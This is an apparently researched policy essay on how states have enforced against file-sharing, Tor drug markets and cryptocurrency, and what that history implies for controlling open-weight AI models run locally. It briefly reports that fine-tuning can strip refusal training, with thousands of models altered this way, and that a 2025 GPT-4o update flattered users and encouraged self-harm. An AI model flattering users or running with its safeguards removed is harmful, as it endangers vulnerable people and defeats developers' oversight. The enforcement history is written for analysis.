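# What State Enforcement Against Decentralized Software Suggests About Controlling Locally Run AI Models

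## What is decentralized software, and where can a state take hold of it?

Decentralized software doesn't depend on any one company or server, so a state can't stop it by shutting one down. The file-sharing system BitTorrent, the anonymity network Tor and the cryptocurrency Bitcoin are well-known examples. For about twenty-five years, police, courts and regulators have tried to stop people from using such software to copy music and films, sell drugs or launder money. AI models that people download and run on their own computers raise a similar problem of control, and these enforcement efforts are the closest thing governments have to a track record.

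Internet engineers use a looser definition. In *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, a 2023 memo for people who write technical standards, Nottingham adopts the network pioneer Paul Baran's definition, under which a system is decentralized when "complete reliance upon a single point is not always required". Nottingham notes that whoever controls a point that others must rely on can watch what they do and stop them from doing it, and so can a state with authority over whoever controls it. A chokepoint is a point of this kind: a person, firm or device that many users depend on and that a state can compel, seize or block.

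### Four technologies

On an ordinary website, one machine holds a file and sends it to every visitor. A peer-to-peer network moves that work to the users' own computers, called peers. *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent* (Cohen, 2003) describes how one such system works. BitTorrent cuts a large file into pieces, typically a quarter of a megabyte each. The publisher starts one computer with a complete copy, called the seed, and puts a small index file on the web with the file's name, its length and a digital fingerprint of each piece. Peers pass on the pieces they have while still collecting the rest, and the software checks each piece against its fingerprint, so peers don't have to trust each other. They fetch the rarest pieces first, which lowers the risk that a piece disappears when the seed goes offline. Once the peers hold a full copy between them, they can carry on without the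 seed.

Tor hides the locations of visitors and servers by passing traffic through a chain of relays, computers that forward it without knowing both ends of the connection. Dingledine, Mathewson and Syverson presented the design in *Tor* in 2004. The Tor Project, which develops the software, describes how a visitor reaches a hidden server. The server first picks some relays as introduction points and contacts them through other relays, so that even they do not learn where it is. It then posts a signed list of these points in a directory spread across the Tor network. A visitor looks up the list, chooses another relay as a meeting place and tells the server about it through an introduction point. The finished connection generally runs through six relays, three chosen by each side, and neither side sees the other's network address. The server's Tor address is a long string of letters and digits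 derived from a cryptographic key, and only the holder of the matching private key can answer there. A Tor market is an online market, mostly for drugs, that customers reach in this way.

A public blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in matching copies. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, describes how signed transactions are grouped into blocks, each with a cryptographic link to the one before. Nakamoto's *Bitcoin*, the paper behind the first cryptocurrency, proposed a design in which each block takes a lot of computation to produce. To change an old payment, an attacker must redo its block and every later one, and overtake the rest of the network, which keeps adding blocks. By Nakamoto's calculation, an attacker with a tenth of the computing power has about one chance in 4,000 of undoing a payment that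 has six further blocks on top of it. The ledger shows everyone which account paid which, and how much, but it does not show names, and nobody has to prove an identity to open an account. Mixers exist because the ledger is public. They are services or programs that pool cryptocurrency from many people so that payments are hard to trace. Some blockchains also store small programs, known as smart contracts, which the computers in the network run, and a mixer can be one of these programs.

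An AI model consists of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a set of files. Many people use AI by sending questions to a company's servers, but the developer of an open-weight model publishes the files for anyone to download. The user loads them into memory with a program such as llama.cpp and types a question, and the computer calculates the answer. A model run this way on hardware the user controls, with no provider in between, is a local model. Nobody else needs to see the question or is able to refuse it. Small models don't need powerful hardware. *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, describes a single Mac mini running reduced versions of the DeepSeek-R1 model entirely offline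 after one typed command. By contrast, the files of Kimi K3, the large Chinese model published in July 2026, come to about 1.56 terabytes.

Anyone who has a model's weights can also change them. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but a modest amount of further training (fine-tuning) can undo this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that thousands of open-weight text models already exist in versions fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. Filters outside the model are even easier to remove, since the user can run the model without them.

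### A matter of degree

None of these systems is completely decentralized. Tor has no central switch that police could use to turn off a market, for example, but the market itself is a website with a server in some building and an administrator who pays for the server and holds the private key to the site's address. If the police find both, they can close the market while Tor keeps working for everyone else, as the FBI did with Silk Road in 2013. The BitTorrent protocol has no administrator or server. It is a set of published rules, and any two programs that follow them can exchange files regardless of what happens to the people who wrote the rules.

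Cohen's original design needed a tracker, a server that stored no part of the file and only told downloaders about one another. A court could order its owner to turn it off. Loewenstern and Norberg (2008), in *DHT Protocol*, specified a replacement in which "each peer becomes a tracker". Every participating computer keeps a small share of the contact list. A search moves through computers whose identifying numbers are progressively closer to that of the wanted file, until it reaches one with the right entry. A newly installed program still needs at least one working contact to start.

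Nottingham regards this as typical, because engineers who decentralize one function often move the control elsewhere, for instance into the governance of a system or the writing of its code. Local AI has a similar problem. According to *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), a study of llama.cpp, people who run models through the usual routes depend on the registries, conversion scripts and default settings of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The chipmaker Nvidia went from almost no involvement in one of the project's shared hardware components to proposing roughly half of its code changes by 2026. These positions give the two companies a good deal of influence over what local users will be able to run next year, but much less over what they run today, because an installed copy of the program and a saved copy of the weights can be run without either company's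 permission.

### Six places where a state can act

Enforcement needs somebody or something within reach, and there are broadly six candidates.

The author writes the software or trains the model. A state can sue or prosecute authors, or forbid them to publish, but an author often has no power over copies that are already out. An operator runs a continuing service and can stop it. The administrator of a Tor market is an operator, as was the company behind Napster, whose users swapped songs directly but found them through the company's index. One person may be both author and operator, and much then depends on whether a court treats that person as an author or an operator.

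Hosts and distributors store the software or pass it on. They include web hosts, app stores, code repositories and model-sharing sites, as well as the internet providers that carry the traffic and can block an address. They are usually registered companies with lawyers and a reputation, so they are easy to find and fairly quick to comply. The payment channel consists of banks, card companies and the exchanges where people turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money. A state can use this channel only where money changes hands, which doesn't happen with a free download.

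Hardware mattered little in the earlier cases, since any home computer could share files or visit a Tor market. It could matter more for AI, because the largest models need specialized chips. The last target is the user, who downloads the files, buys the goods or runs the software. Every system has users, but there may be millions of them, and a state has to pursue them one at a time.

Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, proposes a similar division of responsibility for harm from open-weight models in *Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 essay on his site dri.es. He distinguishes between the developer, who decides on training and release, the repository that distributes the weights, the company that builds a product on them, and the person who uses the product. In his view, each should carry duties for the choices it controls, and governments should block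 publication only in exceptional cases. This works best when all four are different parties. With a local model, the product builder and the user are often the same person, and the permissions, logs and human approvals that Buytaert wants from product builders then depend on the goodwill of the user they are meant to restrain.

### Judging what an action achieved

An enforcement action can have four distinct outcomes. It may end the activity, so that people stop and do not resume it elsewhere. It may suppress the activity, causing a lasting fall in use without ending it. It may displace users or sellers to another service. It may also identify people, which can be valuable to prosecutors even if overall use does not change.

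One action can have several of these results. Suppose the police close a market with a hundred sellers, and a year later sixty of them trade on other markets while forty have stopped selling. Most of the effect is displacement, but some is suppression, and the seized server may also hold records that identify buyers. Calling the closure simply a success or a failure would leave out some of these results.

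The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects something like suppression when a hosting site removes an AI model. The removal would be a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, but a much smaller one for motivated people, who can look for a copy that somebody has saved or posted elsewhere. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) emphasizes displacement, arguing that closing access to open models, on its own, moves the security problem to places that are harder to see and govern. Buytaert argues that before a government blocks a release, it should have clear evidence that the block would reduce the danger and not merely shift access to another country or channel. These are expectations, and the size of each effect has to be measured.

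How easily a state can identify users depends heavily on how the system works. The trackerless version of BitTorrent that Loewenstern and Norberg specified gives the network addresses of a file's downloaders to any participant who asks, including an investigator who joins. A blockchain keeps a permanent record of payments, and Nakamoto warned that if the owner of one key becomes known, links between payments could expose other payments by the same person. A local model leaves no comparable public trail after the download.

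Press releases about enforcement tend to report seizures and arrests, which do not show whether use rose, fell or stayed the same. To find an effect, a researcher has to count users or sales before and after, on the closed service and on its rivals, for long enough to tell a dip from a lasting fall. Even a clear fall may have another cause. Cohen observed that the number of people downloading a given file through BitTorrent rises fast, peaks and then drops roughly exponentially without any interference, so a raid just after the peak would appear to have caused the drop. The sounder studies therefore compare the target with something similar that the police left alone, or with the existing trend.

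It is difficult to count how many people or organizations have a copy of an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues report over 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. But one organization may download the same model many times, and download statistics don't include copies passed on by disk. They also don't measure what people do with the model.

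### A network to return to, or a file to keep

The earlier targets were mostly networks that people had to keep coming back to. Cohen noted that peers rarely stay connected for more than a few hours, so a file stays available only while others with copies keep connecting. Customers of a Tor market return each time they want to buy something. A mixer is of little use unless other people also put money into it. Each time people return, a state has a chance to block, watch or arrest someone.

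A local model has to be downloaded only once and then works offline. Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI releases to show how this differs from a hosted model. When an April 2025 update to the hosted model GPT-4o turned out to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done so with gpt-oss-120b, because it cannot reach the copies on other people's machines.

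The contrast with Napster is only partial. Songs downloaded through Napster also played offline and stayed on people's hard disks after the service closed, but people had kept returning to it for new songs. Users of local models may likewise want new models, so a state that could stop new releases would have some control over future models, though not over those already released. This would do little to stop a person who needs an existing model for one particular crime and has no reason to return. Hardware limits the use of models more than songs, since almost any device can play a song but many cannot run a model of Kimi K3's size. But somebody who already has both the file and a machine that can run it no longer needs the author, the host or the payment channel, and there was never an operator, so the state can act only against the machine and its owner.

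## Why did file-sharing outlive the companies that built it?

Napster could not work without its company's index. Later file-sharing systems removed that dependence, usually in response to a lawsuit. Seltzer's *Infrastructures of Censorship and Lessons from Copyright Resistance* describes how each lawsuit targeted a central company and each new generation of software relied less on one, until the network could run without a company.

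### What each lawsuit removed

In the 1990s people put music on ordinary websites, where record companies could easily find it and demand its removal. Some sites then switched to linking to songs on other people's servers, but the links often broke. Shawn Fanning, who founded Napster, said dead links had inspired him, according to *Resistant protocols*, an essay on the history of file-sharing. His program, released in 1999, sent a list of each user's songs to Napster's servers. A search returned songs from users who were online, and the song then went straight from one user's computer to another's.

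Napster itself never copied a song, but the courts held it responsible because it kept the directory, knew about the copying and could have limited it. In *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), the Ninth Circuit largely agreed with a trial court that had ordered the company in July 2000 to stop helping people copy the record companies' music. *Contributory and Vicarious Liability for Peer-to-Peer File Sharing Services*, a University of Oregon textbook chapter, reports that a modified order in 2001 effectively shut the service down, and that Napster settled for about $26 million and went bankrupt.

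Programmers had already worked out how Napster's software communicated and written OpenNap, which let anybody run a similar server, and many users moved there. The record industry then sent takedown demands to the most popular OpenNap servers, and the number of users fell by 80% in less than six months, according to *Resistant protocols*. There were now many directories instead of one, but each still had an owner whom a legal demand could intimidate.

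The next programs also handled searches without a company's servers. Grokster and Kazaa used a protocol called FastTrack, which turned some users' computers into supernodes that served as temporary indexes of the files on computers nearby in the network. A search went to one supernode, which could pass it on to others. StreamCast's Morpheus used the Gnutella protocol. Some versions of Gnutella had no supernodes, and each computer passed requests to its neighbors. The companies gave the programs away and made money from advertisements on users' screens.

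For a while this design also protected the companies in court. In 1984 the US Supreme Court had refused to hold Sony liable for what people copied on its video recorders, because the machines were capable of substantial lawful use. The Ninth Circuit applied the same reasoning to Grokster and StreamCast because, without a central server, they did not know of any specific copying that they could have stopped.

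### The Grokster rule

The Supreme Court overturned that decision in 2005, in *MGM v. Grokster*, focusing on what the companies had meant people to do with the software rather than on how decentralized it was. Under the rule the Court adopted, a firm that distributes a product with the aim of promoting copyright infringement is liable for its users' infringement. The copyright owner has to prove that aim from what the firm said or did. Knowing that some customers infringe or providing ordinary technical support is not enough.

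The opinion, which WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, publishes on its website, contains much evidence of this kind. A StreamCast executive had written about capturing "the flood of their 32 million users" once Napster closed. Grokster had put codes into its website to attract people searching for Napster. Neither company had tried to filter out copyrighted files. Both earned more from advertising as use of their software grew, although the Court said this would not prove intent by itself.

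The Court sent the case back to the lower courts, and Grokster went out of business. Seltzer points out that its software could continue to work. Installed copies already contained the rules for contacting other computers, and the indexes were on other users' machines. The closure therefore could not disconnect existing users, but it could leave them with aging software and slow the arrival of new ones, because people had relied on the company for the program and its updates.

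Courts also faulted companies for not filtering out copyrighted files. An Australian court ruled that Kazaa's owners could have built a copyright filter into the program, even without a central server. LimeWire, another popular program, had a filter from May 2006 that recognized copyrighted files by their digital fingerprints. But its owner left the filter off by default, and a US court counted that against the company. *Resistant protocols* attributes the end of LimeWire and several competitors to the inducement rule.

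BitTorrent was a harder target. Its protocol did not include a search function, so people had to find files elsewhere. Many independent programmers wrote their own versions of the software. The protocol's author, Bram Cohen, publicly condemned infringement, and his company's search engine removed infringing files on request. BitTorrent also had many lawful uses, such as distributing free software and, more recently, AI model weights. The film studios never pursued the company as they had pursued Napster, and instead went after the websites where people searched for torrents.

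Hundreds of those sites closed when threatened with lawsuits. The operators of The Pirate Bay, the best known, kept theirs open by getting rid of things that could be seized in a raid. They had run their own tracker, and a raid on that server could have interrupted downloads as well as searches, so they shut it down and their torrents listed several trackers run by other people. Later they replaced torrent files with magnet links, short identifiers that a BitTorrent program looks up in the contact list spread across users' machines.

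By 2012 The Pirate Bay's operators had moved the website to rented servers in two countries, and the companies that owned the servers did not know what they were hosting. A server that lost contact with the operators' own equipment for eight hours shut itself down, and nobody could get back into it without a password. The Pirate Bay also offered its catalogue for download so that other people could rebuild the site if necessary. Somebody still had to run the site, however, and it survived partly because its operators accepted legal risks that most of their competitors would not.

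### Back to central servers

Meanwhile many people had gone back to services that worked much like ordinary websites, such as cyberlockers, where users upload large files and share the download links. Other sites collect these links into searchable catalogues. Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018), in *Catch Me if You Can*, cite a 2011 survey of Germans who watched films and series through unlicensed services. About 80% mainly used cyberlockers and streaming sites, and only 2% mainly used BitTorrent. Most of these viewers evidently preferred a convenient service to one that could withstand a raid.

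The US government closed Megaupload, one of the largest cyberlockers, in January 2012. It held more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated material, and links to that material on other sites stopped working. The closure also frightened competitors into changing their services. Within days, Filesonic and Fileserve let people download only their own uploads, which made the services useless for piracy, and many other cyberlockers followed.

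Two studies found that the closure of Megaupload brought some benefit to the film industry. Digital revenue from Hollywood films rose by 6.5 to 8.5%, and cinema revenue rose for large films but fell for smaller ones, which may have depended on pirates to recommend them to their friends. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) review both studies in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*. They argue that Megaupload was hard to replace because somebody would have had to upload all its files again, which is much more work than rebuilding a catalogue of links.

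The closure of kino.to, a German catalogue of links to films and series, supports this. German police seized the site without warning on June 8, 2011, and courts later sent six of its managers to prison. Aguiar and colleagues had browsing records for all of 2011 from 5,000 people in each of Germany, France, Italy and Britain. Almost nobody in the French, Italian and British samples used kino.to, so their records suggested what Germans would have done had it stayed open.

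Before it was closed, kino.to accounted for 79% of visits to unlicensed streaming sites in Germany. After the closure, German visits to such sites fell by only 4.5% relative to the other countries. People who had used kino.to cut their visits by about 27%, far less than the site's share. Aguiar and colleagues found little sign that Germans went to the cinema, bought DVDs or paid for online films instead. Over the following six months, traffic split about equally among a surviving competitor, a new site called kinoX.to, and a group of 17 smaller sites. The next raid would have had to close several sites to affect as much traffic.

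Publicity made things worse. Germans who had never visited kino.to but clicked on news about its closure increased their visits to piracy sites by about 35%. The increase came mainly from readers of articles that named alternative sites or suggested that viewers had no reason to fear prosecution. (Attempts to suppress DVD-decryption code had often made people spread it more widely, as Seltzer notes.)

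### Blocking one site or many

A government that can't close a foreign site can order domestic internet providers to block it. The site stays online, and determined users can still reach it through a copy at another address or a VPN, which makes them appear to be somewhere else. British courts ordered their first such block in 2011 and had added more than 125 sites by April 2015. Over 25 countries had tried the method by 2016.

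Danaher and colleagues studied three rounds of British blocking, using data from a company that pays people to let it record their browsing. The data for the 2014 round covered 24,620 people. The blocks applied to almost everyone, which left no unaffected group, so the researchers compared people who had visited the blocked sites often with people who had visited them rarely or never. If both groups had followed the same trend before a block and the heavy users then departed from it, the block was the likely cause.

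| | May 2012 | November 2013 | November 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites newly blocked | 1 (The Pirate Bay) | 19 | 53 |
| Visits to blocked sites | Down 80–95% | Down 80–90% | Down 88% |
| Visits to other piracy sites | Up at torrent sites | Down at cyberlockers, no fall at torrent sites | Down |
| Visits to VPN sites | Up | Up | No clear change |
| Visits to paid legal streaming sites | No lasting rise | Up 8% | Up 7–12% |

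The last row compares visits by people who had used the blocked sites with the number the researchers would have expected without a block.

The visit counts behind the 2012 result show only partial displacement. The heaviest users' visits to The Pirate Bay fell from about 231 a month to 12, while their visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 to 103, replacing about a tenth of the loss. One visit can lead to many downloads or to none, so the counts show where people went more often, but not how much they copied. A separate study of the same kind of block in the Netherlands did measure total piracy, and found no lasting decrease.

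Danaher and colleagues think the larger blocks worked better because they made piracy more trouble. Somebody who lost The Pirate Bay in 2012 probably knew of another torrent site, but people who lost all their usual sites at once had to find a new one, learn to use it and risk malware. In 2013, visits fell at unblocked cyberlockers but not at unblocked torrent sites. This fits their explanation, because some of the blocked sites were catalogues that had sent people to cyberlockers. If the blocks had worked by frightening people, visits should have fallen at every sort of piracy site.

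These results have several limitations. The data stop three months after each round, so some people may have returned to piracy later, once they found new sites. For 2012 and 2013, the tracking company released only averages for ten groups of users, and the 2013 rise in legal viewing is only borderline significant under a stricter statistical test. Piracy was already falling slightly faster among heavy users before the 2014 blocks, so Danaher and colleagues make no claim about how much those blocks reduced visits to other piracy sites. Their research program received unrestricted funding from the American film studios' trade association, although they report that the association had no control over the study.

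The US government instead seized domain names through the American companies that register addresses ending in .com, .net and .org. One seized address belonged to Rojadirecta, a sports site that a Spanish court had found not liable for infringement, but the site's Spanish address continued to work. Developers also wrote a browser add-on that directed people to the new addresses of seized sites, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, refused a government demand to remove it.

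### Suing and warning users

In 2003 American record companies began suing individual file-sharers. They could easily collect file-sharers' network addresses, the same kind of evidence police use to find people who share child-abuse images. But only the internet provider could match an address to a customer. Providers defeated the first demands for hundreds of names at once, so the companies had to sue in small batches and pay a separate fee for each.

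Record companies had filed complaints against more than 30,000 people by the time they ended their campaign, according to Seltzer. Some of those people were dead, and others were grandmothers who did not own a computer. Researchers at the University of Washington showed how unreliable the evidence could be by getting an infringement notice addressed to their laser printer. Danaher and colleagues cite a 2006 study which found that the threats made people less inclined to share copyrighted files, but that most of the material remained available. A person who stops sharing a popular song removes only one of many copies.

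Under France's HADOPI law, an accused file-sharer received two warnings before facing a penalty. One study found that digital music sales rose by about 25%, but Aguiar and colleagues report that the gain diminished after six months. In Sweden, where a new law made it easier to take file-sharers to court, music sales rose by 36% for six months and then returned to normal as enforcement slackened. A study of warning laws in six countries found no increase in cinema revenue. People seem to have bought more music for about as long as they believed they might be punished for file-sharing.

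### What internet providers owe after Cox

Suing users one at a time was slow, so copyright owners tried to make internet providers cut off repeat offenders. They had some leverage because a 1998 US law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, shields providers from liability for their customers' infringement only if they have a reasonable policy for disconnecting repeat offenders. Sony and other music companies sued Cox Communications in 2018 over a period when it had no such policy, and a jury ordered it to pay $1 billion.

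The Supreme Court threw out that verdict on March 25, 2026. It held that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026). Cox had done neither, and continuing to sell internet access to people it knew were infringing was not enough to make it liable. The 1998 law did not help Sony, because it protects providers from liability and does not create any.

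All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, objected to the reasoning. She thought the majority had needlessly ruled out other grounds for liability, such as aiding and abetting, and had left providers with little reason to keep disconnecting anyone. In *Getting Online Copyright Right*, Cotropia and Gibson (2026) accuse the majority of misreading precedent and distorting the ordinary meaning of "intent".

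The decision makes it much harder for copyright owners to use American internet providers to stop infringement, and the Congressional Research Service expects it to make AI companies and online marketplaces harder to sue over their users' infringement as well. It leaves open whether a state can use providers for enforcement. In Britain, a court told providers which sites to block without requiring proof that the providers had broken the law. Congress could also amend the Copyright Act to give providers a duty that the courts have declined to infer.

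### Did legal streaming do more?

Quintais and Poort (2019), in *The Decline of Online Piracy*, argue that markets, not enforcement, drove down copyright infringement. The history of music gives this view some support. Worldwide revenue from recorded music fell by half in the ten years after Napster appeared, despite the lawsuits against companies and users, which suggests that enforcement on that scale could not rescue the old way of selling music.

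The film studies support the same conclusion. When kino.to closed in 2011, Europeans could not yet subscribe to a flat-rate service like Netflix, and kino.to's users mostly moved to other piracy sites. Netflix opened in Britain in January 2012, four months before the Pirate Bay block, and was much better established by the time of the larger blocks. Blocking nineteen sites may have achieved more than blocking one because it left fewer piracy sites to switch to, but people may also have had better legal alternatives by then. The three rounds of blocking can't separate these explanations, because the number of blocked sites and the popularity of legal streaming rose together.

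Blocking probably pushed some people toward legal services they could already have used. In 2013 and 2014, right after the blocks, heavy users of piracy sites increased their legal viewing by more than the general trend would predict. Streaming alone doesn't explain this, because Netflix was available to light and heavy users alike, and there was no similar divergence between them before the blocks.

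The 2014 blocks added few subscribers to legal streaming compared with the growth of the market. Danaher and colleagues estimate that the blocks produced 44,000 to 60,000 additional subscribers a month across all legal streaming services in Britain, or 2.3 to 3.1% of the 1.9 million subscribers that Netflix alone gained there between 2014 and 2015. Even people who had hardly used the blocked sites visited paid streaming sites more often, going from 1.5 visits a month before the blocks to 2.2 afterward. Most of the move to legal streaming would therefore have happened without the blocks.

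## How did police close Tor markets without breaking Tor?

Governments had to rely on the police because drug buyers, unlike film pirates, who had Netflix, had no legal service to move to. The police rarely had to defeat Tor to find a market's administrator, because administrators also rented machines, received money and wrote emails outside Tor.

A Tor market works much like eBay. Sellers post listings, buyers pay in cryptocurrency and write reviews, and the drugs arrive by mail. The market usually holds the payment until the parcel arrives, and the operator takes a commission. Buyers therefore have to trust the operator with their money and often their home address. Some operators close the market without warning and keep the money it holds, which is known as an exit scam.

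### Finding the operators

Silk Road opened in 2011, and US investigators began an operation against it the same year. *Lost in the Dream?* (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) reports that they made undercover purchases and got inside the market using new accounts and the accounts of cooperating users. According to the criminal complaint against the founder, Ross Ulbricht, an investigator searched the ordinary web for the earliest mentions of Silk Road and found posts by a user called altoid. Months later, altoid advertised for a programmer and asked applicants to write to a Gmail address made up of Ulbricht's name. The FBI arrested Ulbricht in 2013 while he was logged in to the market as its administrator.

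Alexandre Cazes made a similar mistake at AlphaBay, which later became the largest market. According to the US government's forfeiture complaint, AlphaBay's early welcome emails to new users had his personal Hotmail address in the header. At Hansa, a smaller market, police started with a tip about the server's location. Archetyp, a drug market, ran for more than five years before police arrested its German administrator in Spain in June 2025. Eurojust's *Largest illegal trading platform for drugs taken down* (2025), a statement from the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors, credits financial tracking and digital evidence with identifying the people behind Archetyp.

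Sellers also left traces in the mail and on a blockchain with every sale. Police could intercept the parcels, and they could try to follow the payments unless a mixer had obscured the trail. King (2026) reports in *Map shows global dark web crackdown as FBI announces arrests* that the FBI traced two suspected overdose deaths in Ohio to a seller in North Carolina.

Investigators did benefit from a weakness in Tor in one case. In November 2014, police forces from 17 countries closed a large number of Tor sites in Operation Onymous, including Silk Road 2.0, Cloud 9 and a market called Hydra, unrelated to the later Russian market of that name. The police disclosed much less about their methods than they had in the Silk Road case. But according to a 2016 court order in the case against a Silk Road 2.0 staff member, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had recorded his network address while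 running their own computers as relays on the Tor network. Police then got the address with a subpoena. The Tor Project removed the researchers' relays and fixed the flaw in July 2014, and the leads that police have described in later cases came from other sources.

### Where the trade went

These early closures did not reduce the trade for long. Kyle Soska and Nicolas Christin measured total sales across the Tor markets before and after the closures of Silk Road and Silk Road 2.0. According to van Wegberg and Verburgh's summary of that work, sales were higher after each closure than before it. David Décary-Hétu and Luca Giommoni studied Operation Onymous and found only limited, temporary effects. Many sellers left, but prices did not rise, which suggests that buyers had little trouble finding other sellers.

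The increase does not mean that the closures helped the markets. Sales on Tor markets grew strongly from 2011 to 2020, according to *Drug supply>>Dark Web*, a summary from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. They might therefore have grown even faster without police action. But the sociologist Isak Ladegaard linked higher sales to news coverage of the Silk Road cases, including the founder's conviction. Potential customers may have learned from the coverage that such markets existed, much as articles about kino.to led some Germans to other piracy sites.

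In late 2016, in Operation Hyperion, police wrote to, telephoned or visited people they suspected of buying or selling on Tor markets. Swedish police said they had spoken to 3,000 suspects, and Dutch police set up a Tor site naming users under investigation. For *A Qualitative Evaluation of Two Different Law Enforcement Approaches*, Bradley and Stringhini (2019) searched two Reddit forums devoted to Tor markets and found only 116 relevant discussions of the operation. Some users thought it counterproductive because it warned people that the police were watching them. Many of those who reported a letter or visit said the police knew only about purchases from before 2014, so some of the targets may already have quit.

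### Operation Bayonet

By 2017 the police expected users of a closed market to move to another one, and they planned their next operation around that.

The Dutch police spent about a year following up the tip about Hansa's server. The investigation ended with the arrest of the market's administrators in Germany, and the Dutch copied the confiscated servers in Lithuania. They then ran Hansa themselves for 27 days without its users noticing. They also switched off the site's encryption of private messages, so they could read the street addresses that buyers sent to sellers, unless the buyers had encrypted the messages themselves.

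The FBI took AlphaBay offline on July 4 or 5, 2017, while Dutch police were already running Hansa. Thai police arrested Cazes, but the FBI kept quiet about its role because it wanted users to suspect an exit scam. An exit scam was the most popular explanation in the Reddit discussions that Bradley and Stringhini collected, ahead of a police raid or temporary maintenance.

AlphaBay's users then looked for a new market, and people on Reddit recommended Hansa most. They liked its multisig payments, which need more than one person's key to release the money and so make it harder for an operator to steal. Multisig could not stop police from collecting users' addresses, however. So many people tried to join that Hansa had to suspend new registrations for a time. Its weekly sales more than doubled after AlphaBay closed, according to *A distributed resilience among darknet markets?* (Dittus, 2017).

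On July 13, forum users learned that Cazes had been arrested and had died in a Thai cell the day before. They now knew that the police had been involved in closing AlphaBay, but many still considered Hansa the best alternative. On July 18, Hansa banned sales of the opioid fentanyl. Some users approved, partly because they thought the ban would make the police less likely to close the site.

The police closed Hansa two days later and announced the operation. IDPC's *Crypto-market enforcement* (2018), a report from a network of drug policy organizations, cites Europol's figures that the Dutch police had monitored about 1,000 transactions a day and collected 10,000 postal addresses. At that rate, roughly 27,000 transactions went through the market while the police ran it. Forum users called this hypocritical. Closing Hansa immediately would have stopped those sales there, but many buyers would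 probably have gone to another market, and the police would have learned much less about them.

### Did Bayonet work?

Total weekly sales fell after AlphaBay closed, but returned to their earlier level in less than a month. Dittus and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute happened to be recording sales on several markets at the time. They estimated sales from buyers' reviews, which people often post days or weeks after a purchase. Their published figures cover May to July 2017 and so include only about ten days after the police revealed that they had been running Hansa. The figures show how quickly trade recovered from the loss of AlphaBay, but are much weaker evidence about whether any distrust lasted.

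Van Wegberg and Verburgh looked at what individual sellers did. They had been collecting user records every day since January 2014 from the forum of a third market, Dream Market. The forum gained about 20 users a day before July 2017, then more than 60 a day, and as many as 180 on some days. The new users included 220 sellers who registered between July 1 and September 1. The researchers looked up each seller on Grams, a search engine for Tor markets that could connect accounts on different markets by username or PGP key. Sellers use a PGP key to receive encrypted messages and to prove that they are the same person as before.

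| Earlier history of the 220 sellers | Share |
|---|---|
| AlphaBay only | 50% |
| Hansa only | 2% |
| AlphaBay and Hansa | 8% |
| No history that Grams could find | 40% |

Two-thirds of the sellers with a known history had kept both their username and their key. Van Wegberg and Verburgh suspect that many in the last row were also experienced sellers, who had changed everything so that the police could not connect them with their old accounts. The timing supports this. Sellers from AlphaBay began arriving as soon as it closed, but after the Hansa announcement the number of recognizable Hansa sellers stopped rising and the number of sellers without a history went up.

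Sellers who start over lose money because buyers choose sellers by their reviews. A seller with no reviews has to charge less until new ones accumulate, which can take a few months. If the Hansa operation made sellers start over, it hurt them in a way that the closure of AlphaBay apparently did not.

However, the evidence for a special Hansa effect is weak. Hansa was much smaller than AlphaBay, which had more than 40,000 sellers by the US government's count, so one would expect fewer of its sellers at Dream Market in any case. Two percent of 220 is about four people. Some of the sellers without a history may have been real beginners, and the study gives no comparable breakdown for sellers who joined before July, so it is hard to tell whether 40% was unusual. A preliminary version of the study, *Examining the Effects of Operation Bayonet on Dream Market* by van Wegberg, Verburgh and colleagues,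 covered 195 sellers and found that 46% of those with a known history had changed their name or key, compared with 34% in the later version. The researchers also stopped collecting data in September and could not follow the sellers after that.

The Reddit discussions show that the operation damaged trust. After AlphaBay closed, people mostly complained about lost money. Once they knew police were involved, they worried more about their data, and some wrote that losing data was worse than losing cryptocurrency. They also found it hard to agree on a new market, because everybody had recommended Hansa and the next market people recommended might also be a trap.

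But in about 85% of the comments that stated plans after the police announcement, people said they would continue trading. Some planned to be more careful, for example by making small purchases directly from sellers they already trusted. These are only statements of intent, and Bradley and Stringhini could not check how many of the commenters used the markets at all. People who had been frightened into quitting may also have stopped posting.

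These findings can all be true. Suppose a seller gives up an account with a thousand good reviews and opens another under a new name. If his customers buy the same amount from somebody else, total sales do not change, but he earns less and they know less about their new seller. If they buy from him directly, the sales disappear from the market data without any fall in drug use. Total sales are therefore the better measure of whether people bought fewer drugs on the markets, while changes of name and key are more useful for judging how much the operation frightened or hurt the sellers.

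### Using a closed market's records

Police can keep using a market's records after its customers have left. German police led the closure of Wall Street Market in 2019, and the market's data helped investigators identify people behind anonymous accounts. This led to Operation DisrupTor in 2020, which CyberAlert describes in *International sting against Dark Web Vendors leads to 179 arrests*. In 2021 German authorities arrested the alleged operator of another market and gained access to its systems. According to Britain's National Crime Agency, this let officers send information about sellers and buyers to police forces around the world. The resulting operation, Dark HunTOR, led to 150 arrests, according to Eurojust's *150 arrested in dark web drug bust* (2021).

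Operation SpecTor followed in 2023 with 288 arrests, and Operation RapTor in May 2025 with 270. Europol's *270 arrested in global dark web crackdown* (2025) attributes the RapTor arrests to intelligence from the closed markets Nemesis, Tor2Door, Bohemia and Kingdom. Many of the suspects had made thousands of sales.

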